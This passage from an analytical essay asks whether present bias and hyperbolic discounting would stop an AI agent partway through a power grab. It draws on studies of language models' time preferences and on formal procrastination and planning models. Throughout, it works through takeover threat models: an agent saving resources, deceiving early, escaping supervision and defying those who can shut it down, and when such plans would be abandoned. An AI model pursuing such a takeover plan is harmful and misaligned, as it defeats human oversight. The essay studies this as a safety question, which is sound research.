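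Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, also found erratic answers. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between sums of about 20 cents at different dates, and asked for the number of the first question where the model would choose the later sum. The list could yield discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. Some prompts told the model to be future-oriented and others present-oriented. Only two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to using the whole range as instructed. They also favoured earlier money when the prompt described a national disaster, and later money when it cast them as a finance minister. Some other models, including Grok-3, gave the same answer every time. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to think of the future, and its answers were so scattered that Mazyaki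 and colleagues compare the model to a random number generator.

GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic discount curve in one study, but its answers were nearly random in another. The difference in method may explain this. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to many separate choices between two options, while Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a single number about a whole list. A curve fitted to many erratic answers can show an average tendency that predicts individual choices badly.

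Erratic choices could also disrupt a long plan, but not in the way the argument about power grabs requires. That argument relies on a time-inconsistent agent predictably favoring a sooner reward more strongly as it approaches. An agent that chooses partly at random may instead abandon a plan one day and resume it the next.

### Deadlines and frontier models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models, including much stronger ones, on 960 investment questions each. The model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most questions stated a time horizon, and only results within it counted. The researchers called a model coherent if it chose the $20,000 whenever the horizon was one, two or five years, because the larger sum would arrive too late to count.

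Only frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, scored between 95% and 100%. Qwen3-4B scored 24%. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored about 50% because it nearly always chose whichever option was presented first.

The researchers think the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule of taking the early money whenever the horizon was under ten years. But a model that reasoned correctly would also switch at ten years, because that is when the larger sum arrives. Better evidence of shallow reasoning is that at horizons of 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time, the choices of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often depended on the order of the options.

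Coherence of this kind means choosing an option that can work by the deadline. An agent needs this ability to carry out any long plan, including one to gain power, but an agent that has it could still change its mind as a reward drew near.

When the prompt gave no horizon, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year investment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 always waited for $300,000 or more, but waited for $100,000 only 62.5% of the time. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.0016 per day would choose similarly, since it would value the $20,000 at about $15,500, the $100,000 at about $14,600 and the $300,000 at about $43,900. At the human k of 0.013, the $20,000 would be worth nearly three times as much as the $100,000. GPT-5.4's choices therefore fit a patient agent, but they don't show whether its discounting is hyperbolic, because exponential discounting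 at roughly 18% a year would fit them as well.

### Changing a model's patience from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted the time preference of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without retraining it. They first looked for the layers of the network that most influenced its choices between short-term and long-term options. They then added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activity in one layer while the model ran. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term choice rose by a factor of about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%. Adding the vector with the opposite sign pushed the model towards short-term choices. Even stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

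Developers might one day use this technique to make an agent less interested in distant payoffs. The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers call it suggestive. It also covers only impatience, because they did not test whether the steered model would stick to its choices later.

### Why one day's answers cannot prove a reversal

A curve measured on one date shows how an agent weighs several delays on that date. The economist Yoram Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated three properties that such curves make it easy to confuse:

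- *Stationarity* concerns choices made on a single day. The agent's ranking of two payoffs stays the same if both move later by the same amount.
- *Time invariance* concerns a decision that moves together with its payoffs. If the agent prefers 16 today to 30 tomorrow on Monday, it also does so on Tuesday.
- *Time consistency* concerns payoffs with fixed dates. The agent's ranking of 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday is the same on Monday as on Tuesday.

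Any two of these properties imply the third, but an agent can have just one of them, as three agents facing the earlier payoffs of 16 and 30 illustrate. The restarting agent is the hyperbolic agent that takes the 16 on Tuesday. The fixed-date agent is the same except that it keeps Monday's weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The drifting agent discounts exponentially, but its δ falls from 0.6 on Monday to 0.5 on Tuesday.

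| Choice | Restarting agent | Fixed-date agent | Drifting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday: 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday | 16 | 16 | 30 |
| On Monday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| On Tuesday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | 16 | 30 | 16 |

A researcher who asks questions only on Monday cannot distinguish the restarting agent, which measures delays from each new day, from the fixed-date agent, which keeps measuring them from Monday. The drifting agent's answers on Monday fit exponential discounting perfectly, but it still reverses its preference on Tuesday. Monday's answers therefore do not show whether an agent will reverse its preference on Tuesday.

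Halevy found all these patterns in people when he asked them about the same dated payments several weeks apart. At least half of his participants were time-consistent, but about a quarter of those violated stationarity. About half of the inconsistent participants made stationary choices, so a single session would have misclassified many participants.

The studies of language models described here all measured preferences at a single point in time. Tak and colleagues came closest to testing stationarity, because some of their questions offered the sooner sum in two or four weeks instead of today. Comparing "today or in two weeks" with "in two weeks or in four" would have tested it directly. But they fitted curves using only the gap between the two dates, so the curves cannot show whether the starting date mattered.

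A language model that starts each conversation fresh has time invariance almost automatically, because its parameters are the same on Monday and Tuesday and no memory carries over. A question that mentions only delays will therefore get the same spread of answers on both days. If those answers violate stationarity, copies started on Monday and Tuesday will tend to rank the same dated payoffs differently, as happens with the restarting agent.

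Unlike a model in a fresh conversation, an agent in the middle of a plan has a record of what it decided, why, and how much it has already done. That record might keep it to its original choice, as with the fixed-date agent, or its priorities might drift during a long run. A hyperbolic curve measured in fresh conversations therefore predicts a reversal only if the agent's record doesn't affect its choices.

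### A test that would settle it

Suppose an agent is working on a simulated thirty-day project. On day 1, a researcher asks whether it would rather receive a small amount of computing time on day 20 or a larger amount on day 25. The agent continues the project with its memory intact and learns nothing new about either reward. On day 20, the researcher offers the same choice again, and this time the agent's answer determines which reward it receives.

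A single reversal would prove little, because the models' answers are so erratic. An agent that chooses the later reward 80% of the time on each occasion, independently of its earlier answer, will contradict itself in 32% of trials, switching from later to sooner in 16% and from sooner to later in 16%. The worrying kind of time inconsistency would produce more switches to the sooner reward than to the later one.

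The researcher would also need to ask some agents the second question on day 2, when both rewards are still distant, to see how often preferences shift merely because the agent has answered before or done more work. Asking fresh copies only the day-20 question would show how much the agent's memory affects its choice. Varying the order of the options would guard against the order effects that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found.

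### Hypothetical money and an agent's own ends

Even a perfect test with imaginary dollars might show little about what an agent would give up for power. The models in these studies received no money and had nothing to spend it on. A model might answer as a typical person or a prudent financial adviser would, or as its instructions seem to require. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in a week and cited the risk of inflation, which looks more like misapplied financial advice than a desire for cash.

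The test of patience in *EconEvals* (2025) tells a model, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that it is choosing for a user between $100 now and another sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The test repeats each question 20 times and reverses the options in half of the repetitions. This is a sensible way to study an assistant that gives financial advice, but an agent that wanted power would be pursuing its own goal and might weigh time differently.

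There is some evidence that models' stated preferences carry over to their other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and compared the replies with preferences inferred from earlier two-way choices. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. However, the models were only answering questions about imaginary situations.

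In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 15 standard tests of how much the models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these concerns conflicted, such as one about sharing a limited resource. The preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. A statistical model fitted to play in one game had some success in predicting play in the others. The tests did not measure time preference, but the result is a reason to distrust questionnaires about time preference too.

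Researchers can also misread an agent's behaviour. An agent may take a quick reward because it gives later rewards little weight, or because it didn't look far enough ahead to notice them. Abels and colleagues allow for both possibilities by estimating a discount factor together with the probability that the agent looks only one step ahead. Better planning could fix a failure to look ahead without changing the agent's preferences. If researchers mistook that failure for steep discounting, they might conclude that an agent was too short-sighted to seek power when it only needed more time to plan.

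## When an agent abandons a costly plan partway

The tests of language models don't settle whether an AI agent would ever reverse its preferences partway through a plan. If one did, the damage to the plan would depend on when its costs arose. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) formalizes this with a model in which an agent moves towards a goal in steps, each with a cost, and receives a payoff if it reaches the end. The agent may quit before any step, in which case it incurs no further costs and receives no payoff. Kleinberg and Oren assume a naive planner with present bias and no other discounting, so δ = 1.

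### The rule for carrying on

In the simplest version there is only one route, a chain of n steps with costs c₁, c₂, …, cₙ and a payoff R at the end. Before step i, the agent counts the cost of that step in full and multiplies everything later by β, including the payoff. It therefore carries on if βR is at least cᵢ + β(cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₙ). Dividing by β, and writing b for 1/β, gives

R ≥ b·cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₙ.

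The right-hand side is the perceived cost of finishing, which excludes costs the agent has already incurred. Even just before the last step, the payoff counts as a later one, because it arrives after the agent incurs the cost of that step.

Kleinberg and Oren illustrate abandonment with a plan that has two steps, costing 1 and 4, and a payoff of 7. The agent has β = 1/2, so it counts immediate costs double. Before the first step, the perceived cost is 2 × 1 + 4 = 6, which is less than the payoff, so the agent starts. Before the second step, the perceived cost is 2 × 4 = 8, which is more than the payoff, so the agent quits, having incurred a cost of 1 and received no payoff. A time-consistent agent would have finished the plan with a net gain of 2.

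The agent abandons the plan partway only if the payoff falls in a narrow range. Below 6 it would not have started, and at 8 or more it would have finished. Kleinberg and Oren point out that the smallest payoff that gets an agent to the goal equals the largest cost of finishing that it perceives anywhere along the way. The three bounds below are derived by applying their rule to a single chain, and they do not report these bounds themselves.

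### Length alone does little

Take a plan of n steps that each cost c. Before the first step, the perceived cost is bc + (n − 1)c. A consistent agent needs a payoff of nc, so present bias raises the payoff needed by

bc + (n − 1)c − nc = (b − 1)c.

The extra reward needed to offset the bias doesn't depend on the number of steps. If β = 1/2 and each step takes one unit of effort, a ten-step plan needs a reward of 11 instead of 10, and a hundred-step plan needs 101 instead of 100. The bias raises the required reward by 10% for the short plan and 1% for the long one. Even an agent with β = 0.1, which gives present effort ten times the weight of future effort, would complete the hundred-step plan for a reward of 109.

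The perceived cost is also highest at the start. In the ten-step plan it is 11 before the first step, 10 before the second and 2 before the last. At each later step the agent faces the same payoff with one fewer step left, so an agent that starts will finish.

This contradicts the second premise of the argument about power grabs, that the agent will at some later point prefer giving up to carrying on. When every step of a plan is equally demanding, a wavering agent is most likely to refuse at the first step, so a plan with a hundred steps doesn't give it a hundred equally likely points to drop out.

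### How steeply costs must rise

The agent in Kleinberg and Oren's example quits because its second step costs four times as much as its first. To find how large a jump it could have tolerated, compare the perceived costs before two neighbouring steps:

- before step i: b·cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + (all costs after step i + 1)
- before step i + 1: b·cᵢ₊₁ + (all costs after step i + 1)

The second perceived cost is no larger than the first if (b − 1)cᵢ₊₁ ≤ b·cᵢ, or equivalently cᵢ₊₁ ≤ cᵢ/(1 − β). If no step costs more than 1/(1 − β) times the one before, the perceived cost never rises, and an agent that starts the plan will finish it. Each step can cost up to twice as much as the one before when β = 1/2, and up to ten times as much when β = 0.9.

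An agent with time-inconsistent discounting can complete a plan even when costs rise steeply, doubling at each step. In a ten-step plan with costs of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the last step takes about half of the total effort. An agent with β = 1/2 perceives a cost of exactly 1,024 before every step, compared with a true total of 1,023, so it completes the plan for any payoff of 1,024 or more.

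A plan fails when its cost jumps more sharply than this and the payoff is modest. Suppose nine steps cost 1 each and a tenth costs 20, with a payoff of 35 and β = 1/2. The whole plan costs 29, so a consistent agent would gain 6. The present-biased agent perceives a cost of 2 + 8 + 20 = 30 at the start, so it begins. The perceived cost falls to 22 before the ninth step, then rises to 40 before the tenth. This exceeds the payoff, so the agent quits after completing nine of the ten steps.

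| Plan (β = 1/2) | True total cost | Payoff needed to start | Payoff needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Ten steps of 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Hundred steps of 1 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Ten steps, each double the last | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Nine steps of 1, then one of 20 | 29 | 30 | 40 |

Kleinberg and Oren ask how a designer should divide a task into k steps so that as many agents as possible complete it. The task has cost C and payoff R, and the agents' values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the best division, a fraction (1 − C/R)^(1/k) of the agents complete the task. If C is 75 and R is 100, a quarter of them complete it when it is a single step, half when it is divided into two steps and 87% when it is divided into ten.

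The best division into two steps is 25 followed by 50. The next table applies their rule to other divisions of the task.

| Division of a task that costs 75 and pays 100 | Agents that start | Agents that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 75 at once | 25% | 25% |
| 50, then 25 | 33% | 33% |
| 37.5, then 37.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 25, then 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 5, then 70 | 83% | 30% |

Some back-loading therefore helps an agent finish, because it makes the first step easier without making the last one too hard. With the extreme division, more than half of all agents start and then quit, although slightly more finish than when they face the whole task at once.

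### When the payoff is large

The last of the three bounds does not depend on how the costs are arranged. Let C be the total cost of the plan. Before any step, the agent multiplies one of the remaining costs by b = 1/β and leaves the others as they are, so the perceived cost of finishing is at most b times the sum of the remaining costs, which is at most bC. The agent therefore never quits if the reward R is at least bC.

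An agent with β = 1/2 might abandon a plan only if the plan's benefit is less than twice its cost. With β = 0.9, the benefit must be less than about 1.11 times the cost. An agent in this model therefore abandons only plans that were fairly marginal to begin with.

People who worry about power grabs usually have the opposite case in mind, where lasting control over resources is worth far more to the agent than the effort of getting it. If the agent values that control at a hundred times the cost, it will finish unless β is below 0.01. Tarsney allows exceptions for agents that expect to do very well without such power or would have to sacrifice a great deal for it. A power grab would be only marginally worthwhile for these agents, so present bias could stop them, but it would do least to restrain the agents with the strongest motive.

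The downside in this comparison has to include whatever the agent gives up by rebelling. An agent that is already doing well could lose a lot, and then even an enormous prize might not reach 1/β times the total downside. An agent's utility also may not keep growing with the resources it controls. For example, a system whose only goal is to finish one modest project may gain little from controlling a continent.

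### Would a power grab cost most at the end?

A power grab is plausibly back-loaded, meaning its most costly steps come late. An agent could begin by saving money, gathering information or winning people's trust, much of which might resemble its ordinary work. Eventually it would have to defy the people who can switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, goes further and treats the takeover as a single act with a one-time cost, which covers resources used up, damage in the conflict and disruption to the agent's work.

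An agent's own values could also make the later steps of a plan harder to take. Thorstad says he may bend his own scruples from time to time but would not toss them "dramatically aside, even for great instrumental gain". An AI system with weaker scruples of this kind might tolerate small deceptions early on but balk at open harm later. The discomfort would come when it had to act, so present bias would magnify it.

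Naive planners also tend to leave more of the work for later when they can choose how to divide it. In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) imagine a person who needs 12 hours for an unpleasant project and can work at most 8 hours a day. If she starts at all, she works 4 hours on the first day and leaves 8 for the second, because today's hours feel worse than tomorrow's. Suppose instead that she can work up to 10 hours a day, that each hour takes 1 unit of effort, and that finishing is worth 19 units. With β = 1/2, she gives today's effort twice the weight of later effort. An even split would feel like 6 × 2 + 6 = 18 units at the start and 6 × 2 = 12 on the second day, so she would finish. But working 2 hours and then 10 feels like only 2 × 2 + 10 = 14 units at the start, so she chooses that plan. On the second day, the remaining work feels like 10 × 2 = 20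 units, which is more than finishing is worth, and she gives up.

On the other hand, an AI system seeking power is weakest at the beginning, when people supervise it closely and it controls nothing. Escaping that supervision may be the hardest part, and each later step could get easier as the system gains money and influence. The plan would then be front-loaded, and present bias would affect only the decision to start. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic, and it probably varies by plan.

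The danger of the last step is also a poor guide to its cost in the sense that matters here. If humans catch the agent and shut it down, what it loses is mostly its future, and a present-biased agent discounts that loss by the same β as the prize. Let the last step succeed with probability p and have an immediate cost c. If the agent gives up the plan instead, it can expect future benefits worth F, and it loses these if it tries and fails. It will go ahead if βpR − c ≥ βF, or

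pR ≥ F + b·c.

The bias multiplies only c, the immediate effort. With p = 0.6, R = 100, F = 50 and no immediate effort, the agent takes the risk whatever its β, since 60 is more than 50. If the step took an immediate effort of 6, a consistent agent would still take the risk (60 against 56), but an agent with β = 1/2 would not, because the bias doubles the 6 to 12 (60 against 62). A last step that is very risky but takes little effort therefore deters a present-biased agent no more than it would a consistent one.

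Saklakov's model allows a similar calculation. His agent earns r per step, discounts exponentially at 0.99 per step and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step unless it takes over. He assumes that a takeover always succeeds. By his formulas, cooperating is worth about 50r and taking over is worth 99r minus a one-time loss, so the agent will accept a loss of up to about 49r to take over. Adding present bias with β = 1/2 halves this limit to about 24r, but the agent will still take over if the immediate loss is smaller than that.

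The argument's first premise is that a power grab benefits the agent only if the agent completes it. A gradual one might bring benefits along the way, and O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that, for a given total benefit, early benefits make a naive person less likely to finish. In the plan of ten steps that cost 1 each, with β = 1/2 and a total payoff of 12, the agent finishes if the whole payoff comes at the end. If it receives 10.5 after the ninth step and 1.5 after the tenth, it stops before the tenth, because an immediate cost of 1 weighs as much as a later payoff of 2. By then it already has seven eighths of the total payoff. An AI system that gains power gradually can therefore abandon its plan and still have a great deal of power.

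### Impatience and very long plans

The analysis so far has assumed δ = 1, so the distance of the payoff has not mattered. A more impatient agent, with δ below 1, values a distant payoff less, and the main effect is to discourage it from starting. In Saklakov's model, an exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per step would not take over even if it had to give up only one step's reward, because it would value taking over at 9r and cooperating at about 9.2r.

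Hyperbolic discounting gives distant payoffs much more weight than exponential discounting does. Farmer and Geanakoplos note in *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* (2009) that this is because hyperbolic weights fall only as a power law at long delays. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 gives a payoff one step away a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An exponential agent with δ = 1/1.1 gives that payoff the same weight.

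| Steps away | Hyperbolic (k = 0.1) | Exponential (δ = 1/1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.00007 |

The hyperbolic agent gives a payoff 100 steps away more than a thousand times as much weight as the exponential agent does. Suppose a plan takes a hundred steps that cost 1 each, the first of them now, and the payoff arrives 100 steps from now. The smallest payoff for which an agent would start is the sum of the discounted costs divided by the weight it gives the payoff. That is about 152,000 for the exponential agent and about 269 for the hyperbolic agent.

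The hyperbolic agent also finishes. It restarts its discount curve at every step, but when every step costs the same, the payoff it needs to continue falls as the end approaches, from 269 at the start to about 110 halfway through and 1.1 before the last step. It would quit before the last step only if that step cost more than about 91% of the payoff.

Matching the two agents at one step exaggerates the contrast, because it makes the exponential agent very impatient about anything distant. If we match them at 100 steps instead, so that both give the payoff a weight of 0.09, the exponential agent has a δ of about 0.976 and starts if the payoff is at least about 422. The hyperbolic agent still starts for a smaller payoff, because it gives less weight to the costs in between. An AI agent that discounted hyperbolically could therefore be more likely to start and finish a long plan than a perfectly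 time-consistent agent.

### What the chain leaves out

In the chain model, the agent knows every cost in advance and the payoff is certain. A real agent would often find a step harder than it expected and might then give up, but a time-consistent agent might give up for the same reason. The payoff could also be uncertain. If each of a hundred steps carries a 1% risk that humans detect and end the plan, the agent starts with only about a 37% chance of reaching the end. That chance rises with every step it survives, which gives it another reason to continue.

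The agent also cannot wait: it must take the next step now or quit for good. Much depends on this assumption. O'Donoghue and Rabin, whose model does allow waiting, describe a project that takes 1,000 days of effort at a cost of 8 each and one day at a cost of 16. They say that a naive person might complete the 1,000 easier days and never finish. She fails because she can always put off the hard day until tomorrow. An agent on a chain could hardly stop there, because with β = 1/2 the perceived cost falls from 8,024 at the start to 32 before the last day.

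A model with a single chain of steps also leaves the agent no other route to switch to. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, an agent with β = 1/2 can reach its goal by three routes, whose steps take 16, 2 and 2 units of effort; 8, 8 and 8; or 8, 2 and 16. The second and third routes share their first step. The agent takes that step intending to follow the second route, then switches to the third because 2 units now and 16 later seems better than 8 now and 8 later. It still reaches its goal, but it spends 26 units in all, when the easiest route takes 20. An AI system seeking power might likewise drop one plan for another that was worse but easier to begin, and still succeed.

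The model keeps β constant too. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) reviews several extensions, including one in which the agent's bias varies, with a new value drawn independently at each step from a fixed distribution. This brings back some of the danger of long plans, since a single bad draw can end one. If β is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 at each step, the chance that the agent passes step i is

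(R − costs from step i on) / (R − costs after step i).

Multiplying these fractions along the chain leaves only (R − C)/R. The task with a cost of 75 and a payoff of 100 then has a 25% chance of completion whether the agent does it at once, in two equal parts or in a hundred. Neither dividing the task nor back-loading it changes that chance, whereas dividing it helped when each agent kept the same β throughout, and back-loading hurt. The chance still depends on the ratio of payoff to cost. Even an agent with a bias this unstable would complete a plan 99% of the time if the payoff were a hundred times the cost.

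### Sunk costs

People often find it harder to give something up once they have invested in it, even if the investment is gone either way. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, add this *sunk-cost bias* to the model. An agent that quits suffers a mental penalty of λ times everything it has spent so far. This has the same effect as adding the penalty to the payoff, so the agent carries on if

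R + λ × (costs already paid) ≥ b·cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₙ.

The extra term can make the agent finish a back-loaded plan it would otherwise abandon. In the plan with nine steps of 1 and a last step of 20, the agent quit before the last step because it perceived a cost of 40 for a payoff of 35. It had already incurred a cost of 9, so any λ above 5/9 would have kept it going. On a single chain with known costs, finishing always leaves the agent better off than never starting, because it starts only if R exceeds the full cost.

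Sunk costs help least when a plan is most back-loaded, because the agent has spent little by the time it faces the largest cost. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a person pays 1 for a gym membership and must later put up with a yoga class that costs 12, for a benefit of 19. With b = 2 and λ = 1/2, the class feels like 24 and the prospect of wasting the fee raises the perceived benefit only to 19.5, so the person doesn't go.

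When the agent can change its route, the bias may become expensive. Each payment raises the perceived payoff, which justifies a larger payment at the next step, and the agent may keep revising its plan and spending more. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent's total spending can reach, but not exceed, an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their upper limit is

R × ((1 + λ/b)ⁿ − 1)/λ,

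and they construct cases that come fairly close to its rate of growth. With b = 2, λ = 1/2 and n = 10, the limit is almost 17 times the payoff.

They contrast this with an agent that has only present bias, whose total cost they say is bounded by R. That is true on a single chain but not in general. Suppose an agent with b = 2 can finish a task worth 15 at a cost of 10, or put it off for a day at a cost of 1. Finishing today feels like a cost of 20 and finishing tomorrow like 2 + 10 = 12, so the agent puts the task off each day, and after sixteen days its total cost exceeds what the task is worth. But no single step can cost it more than R/b, so its total cost grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

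If AI systems learn present bias from human writing, they might also learn sunk-cost bias from it. Present bias could make an agent drop a power grab just before a demanding last step, but sunk-cost bias would then push it to carry on, more strongly the more it had already invested.

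## When an agent keeps putting off the next step

In the chain that Kleinberg and Oren describe, an agent must take the next step at once or quit for good. Most real agents can also do nothing today and take the step tomorrow. An agent that can wait may fail to carry out a plan it would never abandon, because it always prefers to take the next step a little later.

### Akerlof's parcel

In *Later*, a New Yorker article, Surowiecki (2010) tells how the economist George Akerlof, while living in India, meant to post a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to send it the next morning. The box left when another friend happened to be shipping some things to America. Akerlof later wrote about the episode in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), a paper on how small losses from repeated decisions can add up to a large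 one.

Kleinberg and Oren turn the story into a rule. Sending the box costs c, once, in time and trouble. Each day of delay costs x, because nobody can use what is in the box. The agent counts present costs b times, as before. On day t, sending the box at once has a perceived cost of bc + tx, while sending it tomorrow has a perceived cost of c + (t + 1)x. Waiting therefore looks cheaper whenever

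(b − 1)c > x.

The left-hand side is the extra weight that the agent gives to the trouble of sending the box because it would come today. The day number t has dropped out, so the agent makes the same comparison every morning and reaches the same answer. Suppose that c = 10, x = 1 and b = 1.2. Sending the box today feels like 12, and sending it tomorrow feels like 10 + 1 = 11, so the agent waits. After a hundred days it has lost 100 by avoiding a task that costs 10, although its bias is only 20%. (If the agent also feels today's share of the delay cost as a present cost, the condition becomes (b − 1)c > bx, and in this example it still waits.)

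Only a naive agent can keep this up, because it believes each day that it will send the box tomorrow. A sophisticated agent can also delay, but *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* proves that its cost is never more than b times the lowest possible cost.

### However large the payoff

The benefit of sending the box doesn't appear in the rule. To see why, suppose that a step has a cost c now and brings a payoff R one period later, and that δ = 1. Taking the step now is worth βR − c to the agent, and taking it next period is worth β(R − c). Waiting is better by (1 − β)c, whatever the size of R, because the agent expects to receive R either way. With no deadline and no penalty for delay, a naive planner with any present bias will never take a step that has any cost, even for a payoff a million times as large. This planner resembles the agent with the two-step window,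 which always intended to collect its reward next time.

A small cost of delay makes the payoff matter again, though much less than one might expect. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. The agent's options are then worth

- now: −c + βδR = −c + 0.495R
- next period: βδ(−c + δR) = −0.495c + 0.49005R

Acting now is better than never acting if R is more than c/0.495, or about 2c. Acting now is better than acting next period only if 0.00495R is more than 0.505c, so R must be more than about 102c. For any payoff between about 2c and 102c, the agent considers the step worth taking but puts it off every period, so it never takes it.

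Akerlof's rule gives almost the same figure with less calculation. When b = 2, the agent acts only if it would lose more than c by waiting another period. It loses about 1% of R with each period of delay, so R has to be more than about 100c.

The factor δ can represent a 1% chance in each period that the opportunity closes, either before the agent acts or afterwards, before the payoff arrives, instead of impatience. (If the danger ended as soon as the agent acted, the threshold would be 101c.) For an agent with a possible payoff of 50c, each delay reduces the plan's value by only about half of c, by the agent's own long-run weights. But the agent keeps delaying, and the opportunity has an even chance of closing within 69 periods. If it closes, the agent loses something worth nearly fifty times the effort.

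The next table applies the same formulas to other risks and to a milder bias.

| Chance per period that the opportunity closes | Worth doing (β = 0.5) | Done at once (β = 0.5) | Worth doing (β = 0.9) | Done at once (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | R above 2.2c | R above 12c | R above 1.2c | R above 2.3c |
| 1% | 2.0c | 102c | 1.1c | 12c |
| 0.1% | 2.0c | 1,002c | 1.1c | 112c |
| None | 2.0c | never | 1.1c | never |

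These results depend on the sharp drop in weight between the present period and the next. A hyperbolic agent has no such drop and delays much less. If the payoff arrives one period after the step, the agent thinks the step worthwhile when R is at least (1 + k)c but takes it at once only when R is at least (1 + 2k)c, so it procrastinates when R falls between the two. That range is tiny at k = 0.0016 per day, the figure for Claude and Gemini from Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire. The range widens with the wait for the payoff, running from about 1.6c to 2.5c for a one-year wait and from about 7c to 47c for a ten-year wait. A language model that discounts hyperbolically at this rate would therefore be much less prone to endless delay than one with a true present bias, but the questionnaire couldn't distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience.

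### Projects that people start and never finish

Most plans have several steps, and an agent may put off some but not others. O'Donoghue and Rabin studied this in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (2008). In their model, a project has two stages. In each period, a person can either complete the current stage or do nothing. Once she completes both stages, she receives a benefit v in every later period, forever.

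They focus on the case where δ is very close to 1. The total benefits are then large enough that every project is worth doing, so anyone who fails to complete one must be procrastinating. A naive person completes a stage only if it costs less than βv/(1 − β). This is Akerlof's rule again, with v as the cost of a period's delay. The rule applies to each stage separately, so whether the person finishes the project depends on the cost of the hardest stage, not the total cost.

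Suppose β = 1/2 and v = 7, so the person will complete any stage that costs less than 7. The whole project costs 12.

| First stage | Second stage | What a naive person does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Finishes |
| 8 | 4 | Never starts |
| 4 | 8 | Starts but never finishes |

People therefore start projects and fail to finish them when the later stage is the harder one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that there is no limit to how much effort people can waste this way. With the same β, a person will put 1,000 units of effort into the first stage of a project that would yield 1,001 units of benefit a day, then forever put off a second stage that takes 1,002.

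In an extension of the model, a person who doesn't finish immediately has to repeat the first stage, like a researcher who has to work through her old results again before she can write them up. Because delay now means extra work, some people finish who otherwise wouldn't. But if the second stage takes enough effort, a naive person repeats the first stage over and over. With v = 7 and a first stage that takes 4 units of effort, this happens once the second stage takes 18 or more.

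Having a more ambitious option can lead a person to do nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) point out in *Choice and Procrastination* that people choose a task by its long-run benefit, but whether they ever do it depends on the immediate effort and on what they would lose by a short delay. For example, a naive person with β = 1/2 will do a task today if it takes 5 units of effort and then brings 6 units of benefit a day. If she could instead do a task that takes 20 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit a day, she would prefer it because its benefits would soon outweigh the extra effort. But she would never start it, because with β = 1/2 she puts off any task whose effort exceeds one day's benefit. She wouldn't go back to the easier task either, because she would always expect to do the better one soon.

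### When waiting makes the task harder

So far, the step has taken the same effort whenever the agent does it. Kleinberg and Oren also consider a task whose effort multiplies by a factor μ with each period of delay. If μ is less than b, a naive agent still waits, because acting now feels like b times the current effort and acting next period feels like μ times. With b = 2 and μ = 1.5, a task that takes 1 unit of effort today will take about 58 after ten periods and 3,300 after twenty. If the agent has to complete the task eventually, its bias can therefore make the effort grow exponentially with the number of periods it waits.

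An agent that is free to quit will do so before the cost gets that high. Suppose the payoff is 100. At the start, acting immediately feels like a cost of 2 and acting next period feels like a cost of 1.5, so the agent waits. It keeps waiting until the twelfth period, when the cost has reached about 86. Acting then feels like a cost of 173, and acting one period later feels like 130. Both exceed 100, so the agent gives up on a task it could have completed at the start for a cost of 1.

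Kleinberg and Oren then prove that exponential waste always involves this sort of opportunity to delay. They represent a task as a network of states, with arrows for the steps between them. Akerlof's story forms a fan, a line of states (the box still unsent on day 1, day 2 and so on), each with its own direct link to the goal. Suppose that in a large network, the agent's total effort exceeds the lowest possible effort by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. The theorem says that the network must then contain a fan whose length is at least some fixed fraction of the number of states, if we ignore the direction of the arrows, delete some links and merge some neighbouring states.

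The proof starts by limiting how far the agent can stray in one step. A state's distance is the lowest true cost of reaching the goal from it. The agent never moves to a state more than b times as distant as its current one, because taking the lowest-cost route to the goal would look better to it. To end up exponentially far from the goal, it must therefore pass through many levels of distance in turn. From the last state it visits on each level, a lowest-cost route leads to the goal without passing through any of the more distant states the agent visits afterwards, and these routes form the spokes of the fan.

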